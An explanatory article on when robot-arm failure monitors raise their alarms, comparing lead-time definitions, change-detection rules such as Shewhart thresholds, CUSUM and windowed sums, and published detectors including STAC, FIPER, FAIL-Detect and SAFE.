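Papers on robot arms rarely compare the time left with the time needed. They report how long before some end point the alarm sounded, and the end points differ. Suppose a robot drops a block 8 seconds into a run and carries on with an empty gripper until the time limit. An alarm at 10 seconds comes 2 seconds after the drop but still counts as early if the end point is the time limit.

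| End point | Time in the run | Lead time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Last moment at which a stop would have prevented the drop | 7 s | −3 s |
| The drop | 8 s | −2 s |
| Shortest successful run of the same task | 12 s | 2 s |
| An operator stops the robot | 14 s | 4 s |
| Time limit | 25 s | 15 s |

The same alarm is 15 seconds early or 3 seconds late, depending on the reference point. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) counts the action chunks left until the run ends, which gives the longest warning time in a run like this. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) calls an alarm early if it comes before the shortest success on the same task. By that measure, its monitor was early in 48% of failed runs on the ten long LIBERO tasks, compared with 39% for a version that did not keep learning after deployment. The paper notes that "early" in this sense does not mean the robot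 could still recover. The moment an operator stops the robot is a reference point closer to the danger, but it depends on how cautious and attentive the operator was.

An annotated failure time would be a better end point for measuring warning, but papers define it differently. *FailureSpot* uses the first moment at which the robot no longer makes meaningful progress. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses the earlier of the last drop and the time by which a set share of successful runs had reached a phase that the failed run never reaches. *ReAP* (2026) uses a vision-language model to estimate the failure time from still images, then divides the lead by the length of the run. A lead of 0.1 would mean 1 second in a ten-second run and 6 seconds in a one-minute run, although the robot needs the same time to brake in both.

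The rule for annotating failure times can make detection look like prediction. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, log a stall when the robot has barely moved closer to its target over 25 steps. They test how well a monitor picks out the last 15 steps before the logged time. For a stall, those 15 steps fall within the 25 steps of little progress, so a monitor can score well by recognising a stall already under way. Frequent alarms can also produce long lead times, because some will precede a failure by chance. Mahato and Ren's best monitor gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run even when nothing disturbed the camera images.

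A long warning time before a timeout is the least informative figure for preventing damage. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how long simulated runs stay recoverable. They saved the complete state of the robot and policy at every re-planning step, restarted runs from these states with small random errors in the arm's motion, and counted how often the task still succeeded. They classed a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate was at least 50%.

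All the failures in these tests ended at a time limit of 220 steps (single motions, not re-planning steps). Of 66 failed runs of the policy OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 contained a recoverable state, meaning one from which simply continuing would probably have worked. The last such state came at a median of step 44. Where the robot later dropped the object, it came a median of 34 steps before the drop. A monitor that sounds an alarm when the arm has barely moved for a while did so at step 133 on average. That is 87 steps before the time limit but about 90 steps after the median last recoverable state, although the two figures cover different sets of failures. Poor monitoring only partly explains the late alarms, because the chance to recover often passed so early that an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

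The lead time depends on the planned response as well as on the failure. A different response was a fixed recovery routine in which the arm paused, lowered and released any object it was gripping, and backed away. With this routine, 33 of the 66 failures had a recoverable state, and the median last chance to recover came at step 64. For the policy π0.5, the routine moved the median earlier, from step 90 to step 70.

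### When detection after the event still helps

Late detection can still save a task when a dropped block is within reach, and it can also limit further damage. If a cup has spilled, a prompt stop keeps the arm from dragging the cup through the liquid. A broken glass can't be recovered, so the alarm only protects whatever the arm would have touched next.

In a collision, the first tenths of a second after contact matter most. Suppose an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second meets a rigid surface, and its controller again behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. If the controller reacts in 4 milliseconds and brakes evenly over the next 100 milliseconds, the target position runs 2.7 cm past the surface and the force reaches 54 newtons. If the controller also had to wait up to 450 milliseconds for an image and a prediction, the overshoot could reach about 25 cm and the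 force about 500 newtons, unless the arm's own force limit took effect first. Detection just after contact can therefore prevent most of the harm if it doesn't have to wait for the policy's next prediction.

For stalls and loops, a late alarm mostly saves time, which may not be worth much. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the net effect of stopping and resetting the robot at each alarm, assuming that one reset is equivalent to ten typical successful runs. Ending a failed run 87 steps early then saves the equivalent of about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wastes about 1.24, almost fourteen times as much. Because only 14% of runs failed, their stall monitor would have produced a net benefit only with a false-alarm rate below 1%, and its actual rate was 7%. Stopping at alarms would be more worthwhile if resets were easier or if failures caused damage, which these simulated timeouts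 did not.

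## Why does a threshold on the latest score suit sudden changes and a running sum suit small lasting ones?

Waiting for more evidence reduces lead time. Deciding when the wait is worthwhile is an old problem in quality control, where engineers measure a production line's output and want to detect changes quickly. Sequential change detection, the branch of statistics that grew out of this problem, applies to any stream of numbers, including a robot monitor's failure scores. The theory supports the rule of thumb, but it deals with how large the change in the score is and how long it lasts, neither of which has to match how fast the failure develops.

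### The alarm rules

In the table below, zₜ is the failure score at re-planning step t, μ is the average score in healthy runs, and h is the threshold, which differs by rule. Each rule raises an alarm when the quantity in the second column exceeds h.

| Rule | Quantity compared with h |
|---|---|
| Latest-score threshold (Shewhart chart) | zₜ |
| Windowed score | zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + …, over the last w steps |
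| Running sum | z₁ + z₂ + … + zₜ |
| CUSUM | Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − μ − k), with S₀ = 0 |
| Exponentially weighted mean | gₜ = (1 − λ)gₜ₋₁ + λzₜ, with g₀ = μ |
| Fitted slope | Σ(i − ī)(zᵢ − z̄) / Σ(i − ī)², over the last w steps |

A plain running sum wanders even if the engineer first subtracts μ from every score. After t healthy steps, its standard deviation is √t times that of a single score, so no fixed threshold suits both the start and the end of a long run. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, corrects this with a slack k and a reset to zero, which Bourazas (2026) explains for students in *Statistical Process Control*. Subtracting k as well as μ from each score makes the sum tend to fall during healthy operation and rise only when a score exceeds μ + k. The reset discards old healthy scores, which contain no information about a later change.

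The reset matters most when the shift starts late. With a slack of 0.25 and no reset, 40 healthy steps would leave the sum near −10, and a later shift would have to bring it back up to zero before it could start building towards an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, found the same problem in a more complex statistic that multiplies evidence from the first observation onwards. Its detection delay could grow in proportion to the time before the change. Restarting the calculation at every possible change time shortened the median delay by a factor of up to about 350 in one of their simulations.

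The last two rules in the table follow the trend of the scores. An exponentially weighted mean gives recent scores more weight, and with λ = 0.1 the weight of a score halves about every seven steps. A fitted slope measures how fast the scores are rising, whatever their level. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, describes a simpler method related to the slope, which subtracts the average of an earlier window from the average of the latest one. Averaging is needed because differences between individual scores amplify noise, but it also spreads a single change over several steps and can cause several alarms. To reduce these, the chapter suggests sounding the alarm only when the scores cross the threshold enough times within a fixed interval, and two crossings is often a convenient number.

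### Noise averages out, but a lasting shift adds up

Suppose that healthy scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, that each is independent of the others, and that trouble raises the average by δ. After n steps of trouble, the sum of the n scores is higher by nδ. The noise in that sum also grows, but only to √n, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. The shift therefore stands out from the noise by

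nδ / √n = δ√n

standard deviations. Evidence grows with the square root of time, so doubling it takes four times as many steps.

A shift of 4 standard deviations is clear from a single score, so waiting for a second one gains little. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations is too small to distinguish from noise in any single score, and it takes 36 steps of summed scores to stand out by three standard deviations. That is about 14 seconds at 0.4 seconds per step, the rate in Podolinsky and colleagues' set-up.

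Bourazas gives an example with 20 standardised measurements, where the average rises by about 0.45 after the tenth. None of the 20 reaches 3, so a threshold of 3 on the latest score never triggers an alarm. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 5.597 stands at 1.57 just before the shift. The next three measurements are 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90, which raise it to 3.40, 4.14 and then 6.79, triggering the alarm. Detecting the shift in three steps was lucky, since the average delay for a shift of this size is about 22 steps.

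### How long each rule takes

A fair comparison gives both rules the same average time between false alarms. With independent, normally distributed scores, a latest-score threshold of h has a fixed chance of sounding at each step, so the average number of steps to an alarm is

1 / (1 − Φ(h − δ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With h = 3 and no shift (δ = 0), the chance per step is 0.135%, which means one false alarm about every 740 steps, or five minutes. With δ = 0.5 the chance rises only to 0.62%, and the average delay is 161 steps.

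For CUSUM, Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. Writing a = δ − k and b = h + 1.166, the average number of steps is about

(e^(−2ab) + 2ab − 1) / (2a²).

With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the approximation gives 738 steps between false alarms, which almost matches the latest-score threshold, and a delay of 29 steps for δ = 0.5. It underestimates the delay for large shifts, but that delay is easy to calculate directly. With δ = 4, the sum gains 3.75 per step on average and has a 36% chance of passing 8 by the second step and a 97% chance by the third, so the average delay is about 2.7 steps. The table below counts the first shifted score as step 1 and starts CUSUM from zero.

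| Shift in the score (standard deviations) | Latest-score threshold (h = 3) | CUSUM (k = 0.25, h = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 161 steps (64 s) | 29 steps (12 s) |
| 1 | 44 steps (18 s) | 11 steps (4.6 s) |
| 2 | 6.3 steps (2.5 s) | 5.2 steps (2.1 s) |
| 3 | 2.0 steps (0.8 s) | 3.5 steps (1.4 s) |
| 4 | 1.2 steps (0.5 s) | 2.7 steps (1.1 s) |

The two rules detect a shift slightly above 2 equally fast. CUSUM is 52 seconds faster on the smallest shift and only 0.6 seconds slower on the largest. That 0.6-second delay hardly matters for a stall, but it may take up all the available lead time when a cup is slipping.

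Robot runs are also short. In a 50-step run, the latest-score threshold would detect a shift of 0.5 only 27% of the time, even if the shift began at the first step, whereas CUSUM would detect it in most such runs. The same threshold would give a false alarm in about 6.5% of healthy 50-step runs.

Duration matters as well as size. If a shift of 4 lasts only two steps, as it might during a violent jerk, the latest-score threshold catches it 97% of the time, while CUSUM exceeds its threshold by the end of the jerk only 36% of the time.

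These figures are for a CUSUM with slack k = 0.25. The best slack for a shift of δ is δ/2, so this k is right for a shift of 0.5 but poor for a shift of 4. Raising k makes CUSUM faster on large shifts and slower on small ones, until at k = 3 and h = 0 it is identical to a latest-score threshold of 3. As Bourazas points out, that threshold is therefore the best possible CUSUM for a shift of 6. It is not strictly the best for a shift of 4, but no rule can raise an alarm before the first shifted score, so a better rule could raise it at most 0.2 steps sooner.

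### What the optimality proofs assume

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 on intuitive grounds. Proofs that it is the best rule came later and depend on how "best" is defined. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, considered all rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least γ steps and sought the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case. The worst case covers both the moment of the change and the scores that came before it. Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches this optimum as γ grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result of its kind. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal, not just in the limit.

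Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the shortest achievable delay for large γ as roughly

ln γ / D,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the scores are before and after the change. For a shift of δ in normal scores with standard deviation 1, D = δ²/2. The formula is crude at γ = 740, where it gives 53 steps for a shift of 0.5 instead of 29, but it explains why CUSUM copes so well with strict false-alarm limits. The delay depends on the logarithm of γ. Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens CUSUM's delay for a shift of 0.5 from 29 to about 47 steps. The latest-score threshold would go from 161 to about 1,200.

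The latest-score threshold is also provably optimal when an alarm counts only if it sounds at the first step after the change. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (Moustakides, 2014) shows that the threshold then has the highest chance of success of any rule with the same average time to a false alarm, including rules that use the whole history of scores. The paper also shows that the threshold and the running sum become the same rule when the change is large enough. With one false alarm per 1,000 steps, this happens at a shift of about 6.2, where the average delay is at most 1.001 steps.

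All these proofs rest on the same basic assumptions:

- The scores are independent of one another.
- Their distribution is the same at every step before the change and the same at every step after it.
- The designer knows both distributions.
- The change happens all at once, and for CUSUM it is permanent.

Moustakides relaxes the second assumption for the latest-score threshold, as described below. The best rule also depends on how the designer measures delay. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), CUSUM is best under Lorden's worst-case measure, and the related Shiryaev–Roberts rule is best for the average delay when the change comes long after monitoring began. CUSUM uses the evidence for the most likely starting time of the change, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible starting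 time.

The average time to a false alarm is also an awkward measure for robots, because an operator cares about the share of runs that a false alarm interrupts. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas note that a rule can have a high average and still raise a false alarm early quite often, if it runs for a very long time in the remaining cases. Their method prevents this by guaranteeing that the chance of a false alarm within m steps is at most m/γ, which is 6.8% for m = 50 and γ = 740. The method doesn't require knowledge of either distribution, but it does require independent observations.

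### When a late alarm is worthless

Under Lorden's criterion, the penalty grows steadily with delay, so an alarm after 30 steps is worse than one after 20 but still has some value. That fits a stall, where a late alarm still saves some time, but not an arm about to hit a shelf. An alarm that leaves less than the required lead time cannot prevent the collision, whether it is one step late or twenty. For such failures, the designer should maximise the chance of an alarm before the deadline instead of minimising the average delay.

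Satellite navigation has the same problem, because a receiver must warn its user of a misleading position within a set time. In *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*, Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017) reasoned that the best rule should use about as many observations as the deadline allows. The latest-score threshold is optimal for a deadline of one step, CUSUM is optimal with no deadline, and a windowed sum lies between them. For a window as long as the deadline, they proved that the chance of a false alarm within M steps is at most 1 − p₀^M, where p₀ is the probability that the sum over a healthy window stays below the threshold. They also proved that the chance of missing the deadline is at most p₁, the probability that the sum over a fully shifted window stays below the threshold.

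In the earlier example, the sum of five healthy scores has a standard deviation of √5, so a threshold of 3√5, or about 6.7, gives each window the same 0.135% chance of a false alarm as a threshold of 3 gives a single score. The limit on false alarms in a 50-step run is then the same 6.5%. The next table shows how often each rule misses two deadlines, with CUSUM again at k = 0.25 and h = 8 and starting from zero.

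| Deadline and shift | Latest score | Sum of last five scores | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.4 s), shift of 4 | 16% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 5 steps (2 s), shift of 2 | 42% | At most 7% | 36% |

The windowed sum performs badly for the one-step deadline because four of its five scores are still healthy. For the five-step deadline, it performs far better than either alternative, although CUSUM and the latest-score threshold had similar average delays for this shift. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 2 would come much closer to the windowed sum. The example therefore supports matching the rule's memory to the deadline more strongly than it supports choosing a window over a well-tuned CUSUM. The windowed sum did outperform the existing alternatives in tests by Egea-Roca and colleagues on detecting reflected satellite signals.

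Egea-Roca and colleagues had no proof that a windowed sum is the best rule for deadlines longer than one step. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, have since found the exact optimum, at least when success is averaged over the possible times of the change. Let ℓₜ be the likelihood ratio of the latest score, meaning how many times more probable that score is after the change than before it. For a deadline of m steps, the optimal rule computes

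ℓₜ + ℓₜℓₜ₋₁ + … + ℓₜℓₜ₋₁⋯ℓₜ₋ₘ₊₁.

The first term measures the evidence that the change began at this step, the second measures the evidence that it began one step ago, and so on up to m − 1 steps ago. Earlier changes are irrelevant because the deadline for detecting them has passed. When m = 1, only the first term remains, and the rule becomes a threshold on the latest score.

The optimal rule is more complicated than a windowed sum because its threshold changes. A high recent score favors waiting, since that score will still count at the next step. Calculating the changing threshold in advance is practical only for deadlines of two or perhaps three steps. A fixed threshold is nearly as good, even in the worst case, once the deadline is much longer than ln γ / D. For γ = 740, ln γ / D is 3.3 steps (1.3 seconds) with a shift of 2, but 53 steps with a shift of 0.5, which is longer than the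 whole run.

### Where robot scores depart from the theory

Successive failure scores are rarely independent. Consecutive images show nearly the same scene, and consecutive action chunks may cover some of the same time steps. If one score is high by chance, the next is likely to be high as well, so a running sum counts much of the same evidence twice. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM set for one false alarm every 200 steps instead gives one every 38 steps when each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. At 0.4 seconds per step, the time between false alarms falls from 80 seconds to about 15.

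Correlation between successive scores affects a latest-score threshold much less than it affects CUSUM. It doesn't change how often a single score exceeds the threshold, although it bunches those moments together. Calibrating CUSUM on whole successful runs can restore its false-alarm rate, but not its speed. With this correlation, the noise in a sum of n scores grows to about √(3n) instead of √n, so three scores provide only as much evidence as one independent score. The shift of 0.5 that took 36 steps to stand out by three standard deviations now takes 108.

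The standard remedy for correlation between successive scores is to predict each score from the previous one and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are roughly independent. This also weakens the signal from a small lasting shift more than the signal from a sudden jump. With a correlation of 0.5, a lasting shift appears in the errors at full size for one step and at half size afterwards, because each later prediction already includes half of the shift.

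The normal level of the score also changes during a task. A policy may be less certain while grasping than while moving through free air, so a healthy score can rise for several seconds. Suppose it rises by one standard deviation for ten steps. A threshold of 3 on the latest score gives a false alarm in about 20% of healthy runs during that phase. CUSUM climbs by 0.75 per step, or 7.5 in total, and gives a false alarm in roughly half of them. A running sum responds to small lasting shifts, and it cannot distinguish harmless shifts from dangerous ones unless μ follows the phase of the task.

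Moustakides worked out how best to adjust the latest-score threshold when the normal level varies in a known way. The threshold should vary too, so that the chance of detecting a change is the same at every step. For robots, this variation is hard to know in advance because the timing differs between runs. One run may reach the grasp at step 10 and another at step 18, so a threshold that depends only on the time since the start will often be set for the wrong phase.

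A drifting robot's score is more likely to climb gradually than to jump to a new level and stay there. CUSUM still works in this case, and the manual for the statistics software JMP, *CUSUM Control Charts*, recommends it for gradual drift. However, its advantage over a threshold on the latest score is smaller, because a gradual climb eventually becomes a large shift. If the average score rises by 0.05 standard deviations per step, the latest-score threshold of 3 raises an alarm after about 30 steps (12 seconds) on average, and the CUSUM from the earlier comparison does so after roughly 20 (8 seconds). The ratio between these delays is much smaller than for a constant shift of 0.5.

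A sum usually gives stronger evidence of a ramp than a fitted slope does. After 20 steps of the same ramp, the sum of those 20 scores is 2.3 standard deviations above normal, while the fitted slope is 1.3 above. The slope ignores the level of the scores, which is useful evidence if the normal level is known. The slope is better when that level is uncertain, for instance because a new kitchen raises every score by the same amount. That constant increase would add to the sum and could cause a false alarm, but it wouldn't change the slope.

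How quickly the score's rise accelerates can matter more than whether the failure counts as slow. If the score is proportional to a position error that grows by 50% per step, it goes from one standard deviation above normal to more than three in three steps. The latest score is then strong evidence by itself, and adding the earlier, weaker scores helps little. Conversely, if a grip fails suddenly but the fingers are barely visible to the camera, the score may rise by only half a standard deviation and stay there. A threshold on the latest score would probably miss this failure for the rest of the run.

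## Do tests on robot policies bear the rule out?

In theory, the choice of alarm rule depends on how large a change in the score is and how long it lasts. Experiments on robot policies more often start from the kind of failure, as Agia and colleagues did in 2024 with a monitor named Sentinel. They separated erratic failures, in which the policy keeps changing its plan, from task-progression failures, in which it acts consistently but does not complete the task. Each category has its own detector, and an alarm from either detector stops the robot. Agia's 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, kept the same division.

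### A running sum for erratic behaviour

Sentinel's detector for erratic failures is STAC, short for statistical temporal action consistency. At each re-planning step, it draws between 32 and 256 action chunks from the policy and compares them with the chunks from the step before, over the motions that both sets cover. One version measures the distance between the two sets as

D = (average similarity within the old set) + (average similarity within the new set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

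Similarity is 1 for identical plans and approaches 0 as the distance between plans grows. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If half of the plans go left and half go right at both steps, the two sets match and D is close to 0. If all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right, D approaches 2.

STAC adds up these distances from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold from the final totals of successful runs. The distances are never negative, so the total never falls, and a successful run that ends below the threshold was below it throughout.

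Under the rule of thumb, erratic behaviour would call for a threshold on the latest distance, but Agia and colleagues use a running sum for two reasons. A sum can reveal jitter, where each distance is only slightly larger than usual but stays that way for the whole run, and it can reveal a policy that changes its plan more often than normal. Both reasons agree with change-detection theory, because both describe small or repeated shifts in the score. An arm that moves erratically can still produce a long series of unremarkable scores.

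The sum is much less suited to detecting a single sudden, large change of plan. Suppose healthy distances average 0.1, the threshold is 3, and a sudden change at step 11 produces a distance of 1 (all invented numbers). That change raises the total from 1 to 2. If the distances then return to normal, the alarm sounds 11 steps later, which is about 9 seconds in the box-closing task described below. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 on the latest distance would have sounded at step 11.

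### Both detectors on both kinds of failure

Sentinel's second detector is a general-purpose vision-language model that receives a video of the run with about one image per second, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. Following its prompt, the model writes questions about the motion of the robot and the objects, answers them, assesses the progress and finishes with "ok" or "failure". One of the models, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to reply. Agia and colleagues accepted this delay because a lack of progress rarely needs an immediate response.

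The tests of both detectors ran in simulation. In Close Box, two robots fold the three lids of a box within 24 seconds. In Cover Object, they pull a cloth over a box within 13 seconds. Most of the failures occurred in scenes that differ from the policy's training data, and the alarm times below come from those scenes.

| Test | Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
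| Close Box, mainly erratic failures | STAC | 99% | 6% | 14.7 s |
| Close Box, mainly erratic failures | Video monitor | 77% | 9% | 21.0 s |
| Close Box, mainly task-progression failures | STAC | 65% | 3% | 9.1 s |
| Close Box, mainly task-progression failures | Video monitor | 88% | 11% | 22.0 s |
| Cover Object, mainly task-progression failures | STAC | 12% | 7% | 7.7 s |
| Cover Object, mainly task-progression failures | Video monitor | 85% | 7% | 12.0 s |

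Across the two task-progression tests, STAC alone caught 44% of failures, and STAC and the video monitor together caught 93%. When a real robot pushed a chair under a table, STAC caught eight of ten failures, the video monitor caught nine, and the pair caught all ten.

The two tasks behind the 44% average had very different results. In Cover Object, the policy usually lets go of the cloth before reaching the box, and does so without changing its plan. The distances therefore stay normal, and so does their sum. A different alarm rule would not have helped, because the score contained almost no sign of the failure.

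Cover Object also shows that Sentinel's two categories don't match the division into sudden and slow failures. Letting go of a cloth takes only a moment, so it is a sudden failure in the sense used here, but Agia and colleagues count it as a task-progression failure because the policy acts consistently. The reverse happens in PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The policy tends to fail by settling on a position where the block overlaps its target but points the wrong way, which resembles a stall. STAC nevertheless reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm) above 90%.

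The percentages for each category are also approximate. Agia and colleagues categorized whole tests rather than individual runs, and they note that Close Box can produce both kinds of failure. Some of the 65% that STAC caught in the task-progression version may therefore have been erratic failures.

The video monitor's results are better evidence that it recognises failures than that it gives useful warning. Agia and colleagues queried it only twice per run, and its average alarm times are close to the time limits. The reported times also do not seem to include the delay before the monitor replies, and a reply that takes 14 seconds would arrive after a 13-second run had ended. The models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models could do.

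Sentinel's tests leave the choice of alarm rule open. Apart from the vision-language models, every detector in the comparison used a running sum.

### Running sum, window and latest score

Römer and colleagues came closer to a direct test in 2025. Their detector, FIPER, uses the two scores described earlier, one for unfamiliar scenes and one for the entropy of the planned actions. It sums each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds. On three simulated and two real tasks, they compared windowed sums with running sums and, separately, with the latest score alone.

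The running sum could be more accurate than the window, but its alarms came much later. It did best on tasks where failed runs last much longer than successful ones, and Römer and colleagues concluded that it detected failures mainly by the length of the run. For example, if every score is 1 and successful runs last 30 steps, a threshold of 36 triggers an alarm at step 37 in every run that continues to a 50-step time limit, even though the scores contain no information about failure.

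Xu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran STAC on their own simulated tasks. In nearly all of them, STAC's average alarm time was later than the average time at which successful runs ended. They considered such late detection impractical, although STAC was the most accurate detector in 4 of their 16 comparisons.

In tests by Römer and colleagues, using only the latest score raised alarms slightly earlier than using a window, but most successful runs set off a false alarm. Healthy runs often contain isolated unusual moments, which a sum over a window dilutes.

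The threshold probably accounts for part of this result. In the comparison with the latest score, Römer and colleagues gave each step its own threshold, set at a chosen percentile of the healthy scores for that step. This controls the chance of a false alarm at each step but not over a whole run. At the 95th percentile, 50 independent scores would cause a false alarm in about 92% of healthy runs. Neighbouring ten-step sums share most of their terms, so they tend to cross their thresholds together, and fewer runs contain a crossing. Calibrating on the peak of each run would have given both rules the same false-alarm rate, and any remaining difference would have been in how many failures they caught and how soon.

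The threshold affected FIPER itself just as strongly. With a separate percentile threshold for each step, it caught 91% of failures and gave false alarms in 35% of successful runs. With a conformal band, which does limit false alarms over a whole run, it caught 72% and gave false alarms in 16%. The average alarm also came later with the band, at 47% of the time limit instead of 30%.

Römer and colleagues judged the window best overall by a measure that gives less credit for later alarms. An alarm halfway to the time limit earns half the credit of one at the start. This sensibly penalises a detector that waits for a run to become too long, but it also penalises prompt detection of a late failure. If a robot drops an object 80% of the way to the time limit, an immediate alarm earns a fifth of the full credit. They also chose the window length, from 1 to 50 steps, by its performance on the same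 tasks. Longer windows were generally more accurate but slower, and the best length differed between scores.

### A latest-score threshold that catches more than drops

Xu and colleagues based their detector, FAIL-Detect, on the latest score. Their best-performing score comes from a neural network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Familiar observations land near the centre and unfamiliar ones further out, so the score is the squared distance from the centre. At each point in a run, the threshold is the average healthy score for that point plus a margin.

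Some of their examples fit the rule of thumb well. In the task of placing a square on a peg, the score jumped when the square slipped from the gripper. In another task, the score jumped when two arms dropped the hammer they were passing between them.

The same detector raised alarms on a real robot when an arm failed to complete a fold in a towel. A bad fold is a lasting error rather than a sudden event like a drop, but the theory can explain why a threshold on the latest score still detects it. If the unfinished fold looks very different from anything in a successful run, the score shifts so much that one observation is enough.

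These are individual examples, and the detection rates combine all kinds of failure. Xu and colleagues took the best-performing score in each test, and the balanced accuracy of these scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. The peg task alone produced both slips and missed pickups, so an average could hide poor detection of either.

The jumps may also have a simpler cause than a general ability to recognise drops. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied on basic information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open or closed. When a square slips out, the fingers can close further than usual at that point in the task. A detector that relies on this sign might miss a drop that doesn't change the fingers' position.

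### Adding up inside the score

Some detectors accumulate evidence before the alarm rule is applied, which makes it hard to classify them by their rule alone. *SAFE* has two versions that read the same internal features of a VLA. The first uses a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network without memory, to turn the features of each step into a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the sum of these numbers so far:

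sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)),

where eₜ stands for the features at step t, g is the network, and σ is a function that confines its output to the range from 0 to 1. The second version uses an LSTM, a network with an internal memory that it updates at every step, and its score always stays between 0 and 1. Both versions compare the current score with a threshold that varies during the run. The alarm rule therefore looks only at the latest value, but in the MLP version that value is a running sum.

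Training encourages the MLP version to recognise bad runs early. It rewards a high running total of the model's outputs at every step of a failed run and a low one at every step of a successful run. In a 50-step run, the first output is part of all 50 totals and the last is part of only one, so the first carries 50 times as much weight, even if the robot was still doing well then.

The two versions performed almost equally. The 78% given earlier for unfamiliar simulated tasks is the MLP version's result, and the LSTM version reached 77%. On familiar tasks, the MLP version reached 81.4% and the LSTM version 82.3%.

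Run length could have inflated the sum's results, but a later experiment suggests that they do not depend on it. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) retrained both versions on simulated runs of the policy OpenVLA and compared scores after exactly 60 actions, when none of the 1,400 test runs had ended. A failed run scored higher than a successful one 80.6% of the time with the MLP version and 74.1% with the LSTM. Since all the runs were equally long when scored, length cannot explain the sum's lead. However, both versions use information from earlier steps, so the comparison does not test whether either is better than a network that uses only the latest features.

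*SAFE* also gives examples of alarms on a real robot, one after the policy froze and another after an object slipped from the gripper. A running sum can catch a slip if the steps that follow also look bad, as they may when the arm carries on with an empty gripper. The slip alone can't raise the sum much, because each step adds at most 1. If healthy steps add 0.2, steps after the slip add 0.9, and the threshold at each step is 3 above a healthy run's total, the alarm sounds on the fifth step after the slip.

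Zhu and colleagues' predictor accumulates information differently, by averaging OpenVLA's internal features from the tenth action onwards. It combines this average with statistics about the robot's commands and the type of change in the scene, such as new lighting. After 60 actions, a failed run had a higher predicted risk than a successful one 85.0% of the time, compared with 79.1% without the averaged features.

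The gain of six percentage points can't all be credited to accumulation, because removing the average also removes all the predictor's information about the policy's internal features, and the remaining command statistics are themselves averages over the run. A comparison with a predictor that uses only the current step's features isolates the effect of accumulation better. In that comparison, averaging reduced the typical step-to-step change in estimated risk from 3.5 to 0.7 percentage points. A steadier estimate helps avoid brief false alarms but isn't necessarily more accurate.

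An average over the whole run also responds slowly to late events. The latest step contributes 1/51 of the average after 60 actions and 1/111 after 120, so a drop then would barely change the averaged features at first. A stall would affect them more, but only gradually. If the arm stops at action 68, the stall makes up about half of the average by action 120.

Zhu and colleagues describe a run much like this. At action 60, the robot showed no obvious problem and its predicted risk was 42%, below the alarm threshold of 50%. It hardly moved from about action 68 to action 180, and it ran out of time. A monitor that decided only once, at action 60, could not have detected a stall that had not yet begun.

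Checking at every step would avoid that problem but causes many more false alarms, even with accumulated inputs. By action 60, the predicted risk had reached the threshold at least once in 83.5% of failed runs and 50.7% of successful ones. A single check at action 60 caught 70.7% of failures and raised false alarms in 12.5% of successful runs. Zhu and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 50%, which does not account for the number of checks.

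### Too many things change at once

The alarm rule is only one of several differences between these detectors.

| Detector | Input to the alarm rule | Threshold | Policies tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Running sum of scores | Constant | Diffusion policies |
| FIPER | Windowed sums of two scores | Varies during the run | Diffusion and flow-matching policies |
| FAIL-Detect | Latest score | Varies during the run | Diffusion and flow-matching policies |
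| *SAFE*, MLP version | Running sum of network outputs | Varies during the run | VLAs |
| *SAFE*, LSTM version | Output of a network with memory | Varies during the run | VLAs |
| VLA-Scope | Risk based on running averages | Constant | One VLA |

(Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion that also turns random numbers into actions.)

Changing the score can affect detection far more than any plausible change to the alarm rule. In the erratic version of Close Box, Agia and colleagues also tested the variance of the policy's sampled actions as a score, again with a running sum. It caught 26% of failures with false alarms in 4% of successful runs, while STAC caught 99% with false alarms in 6%.

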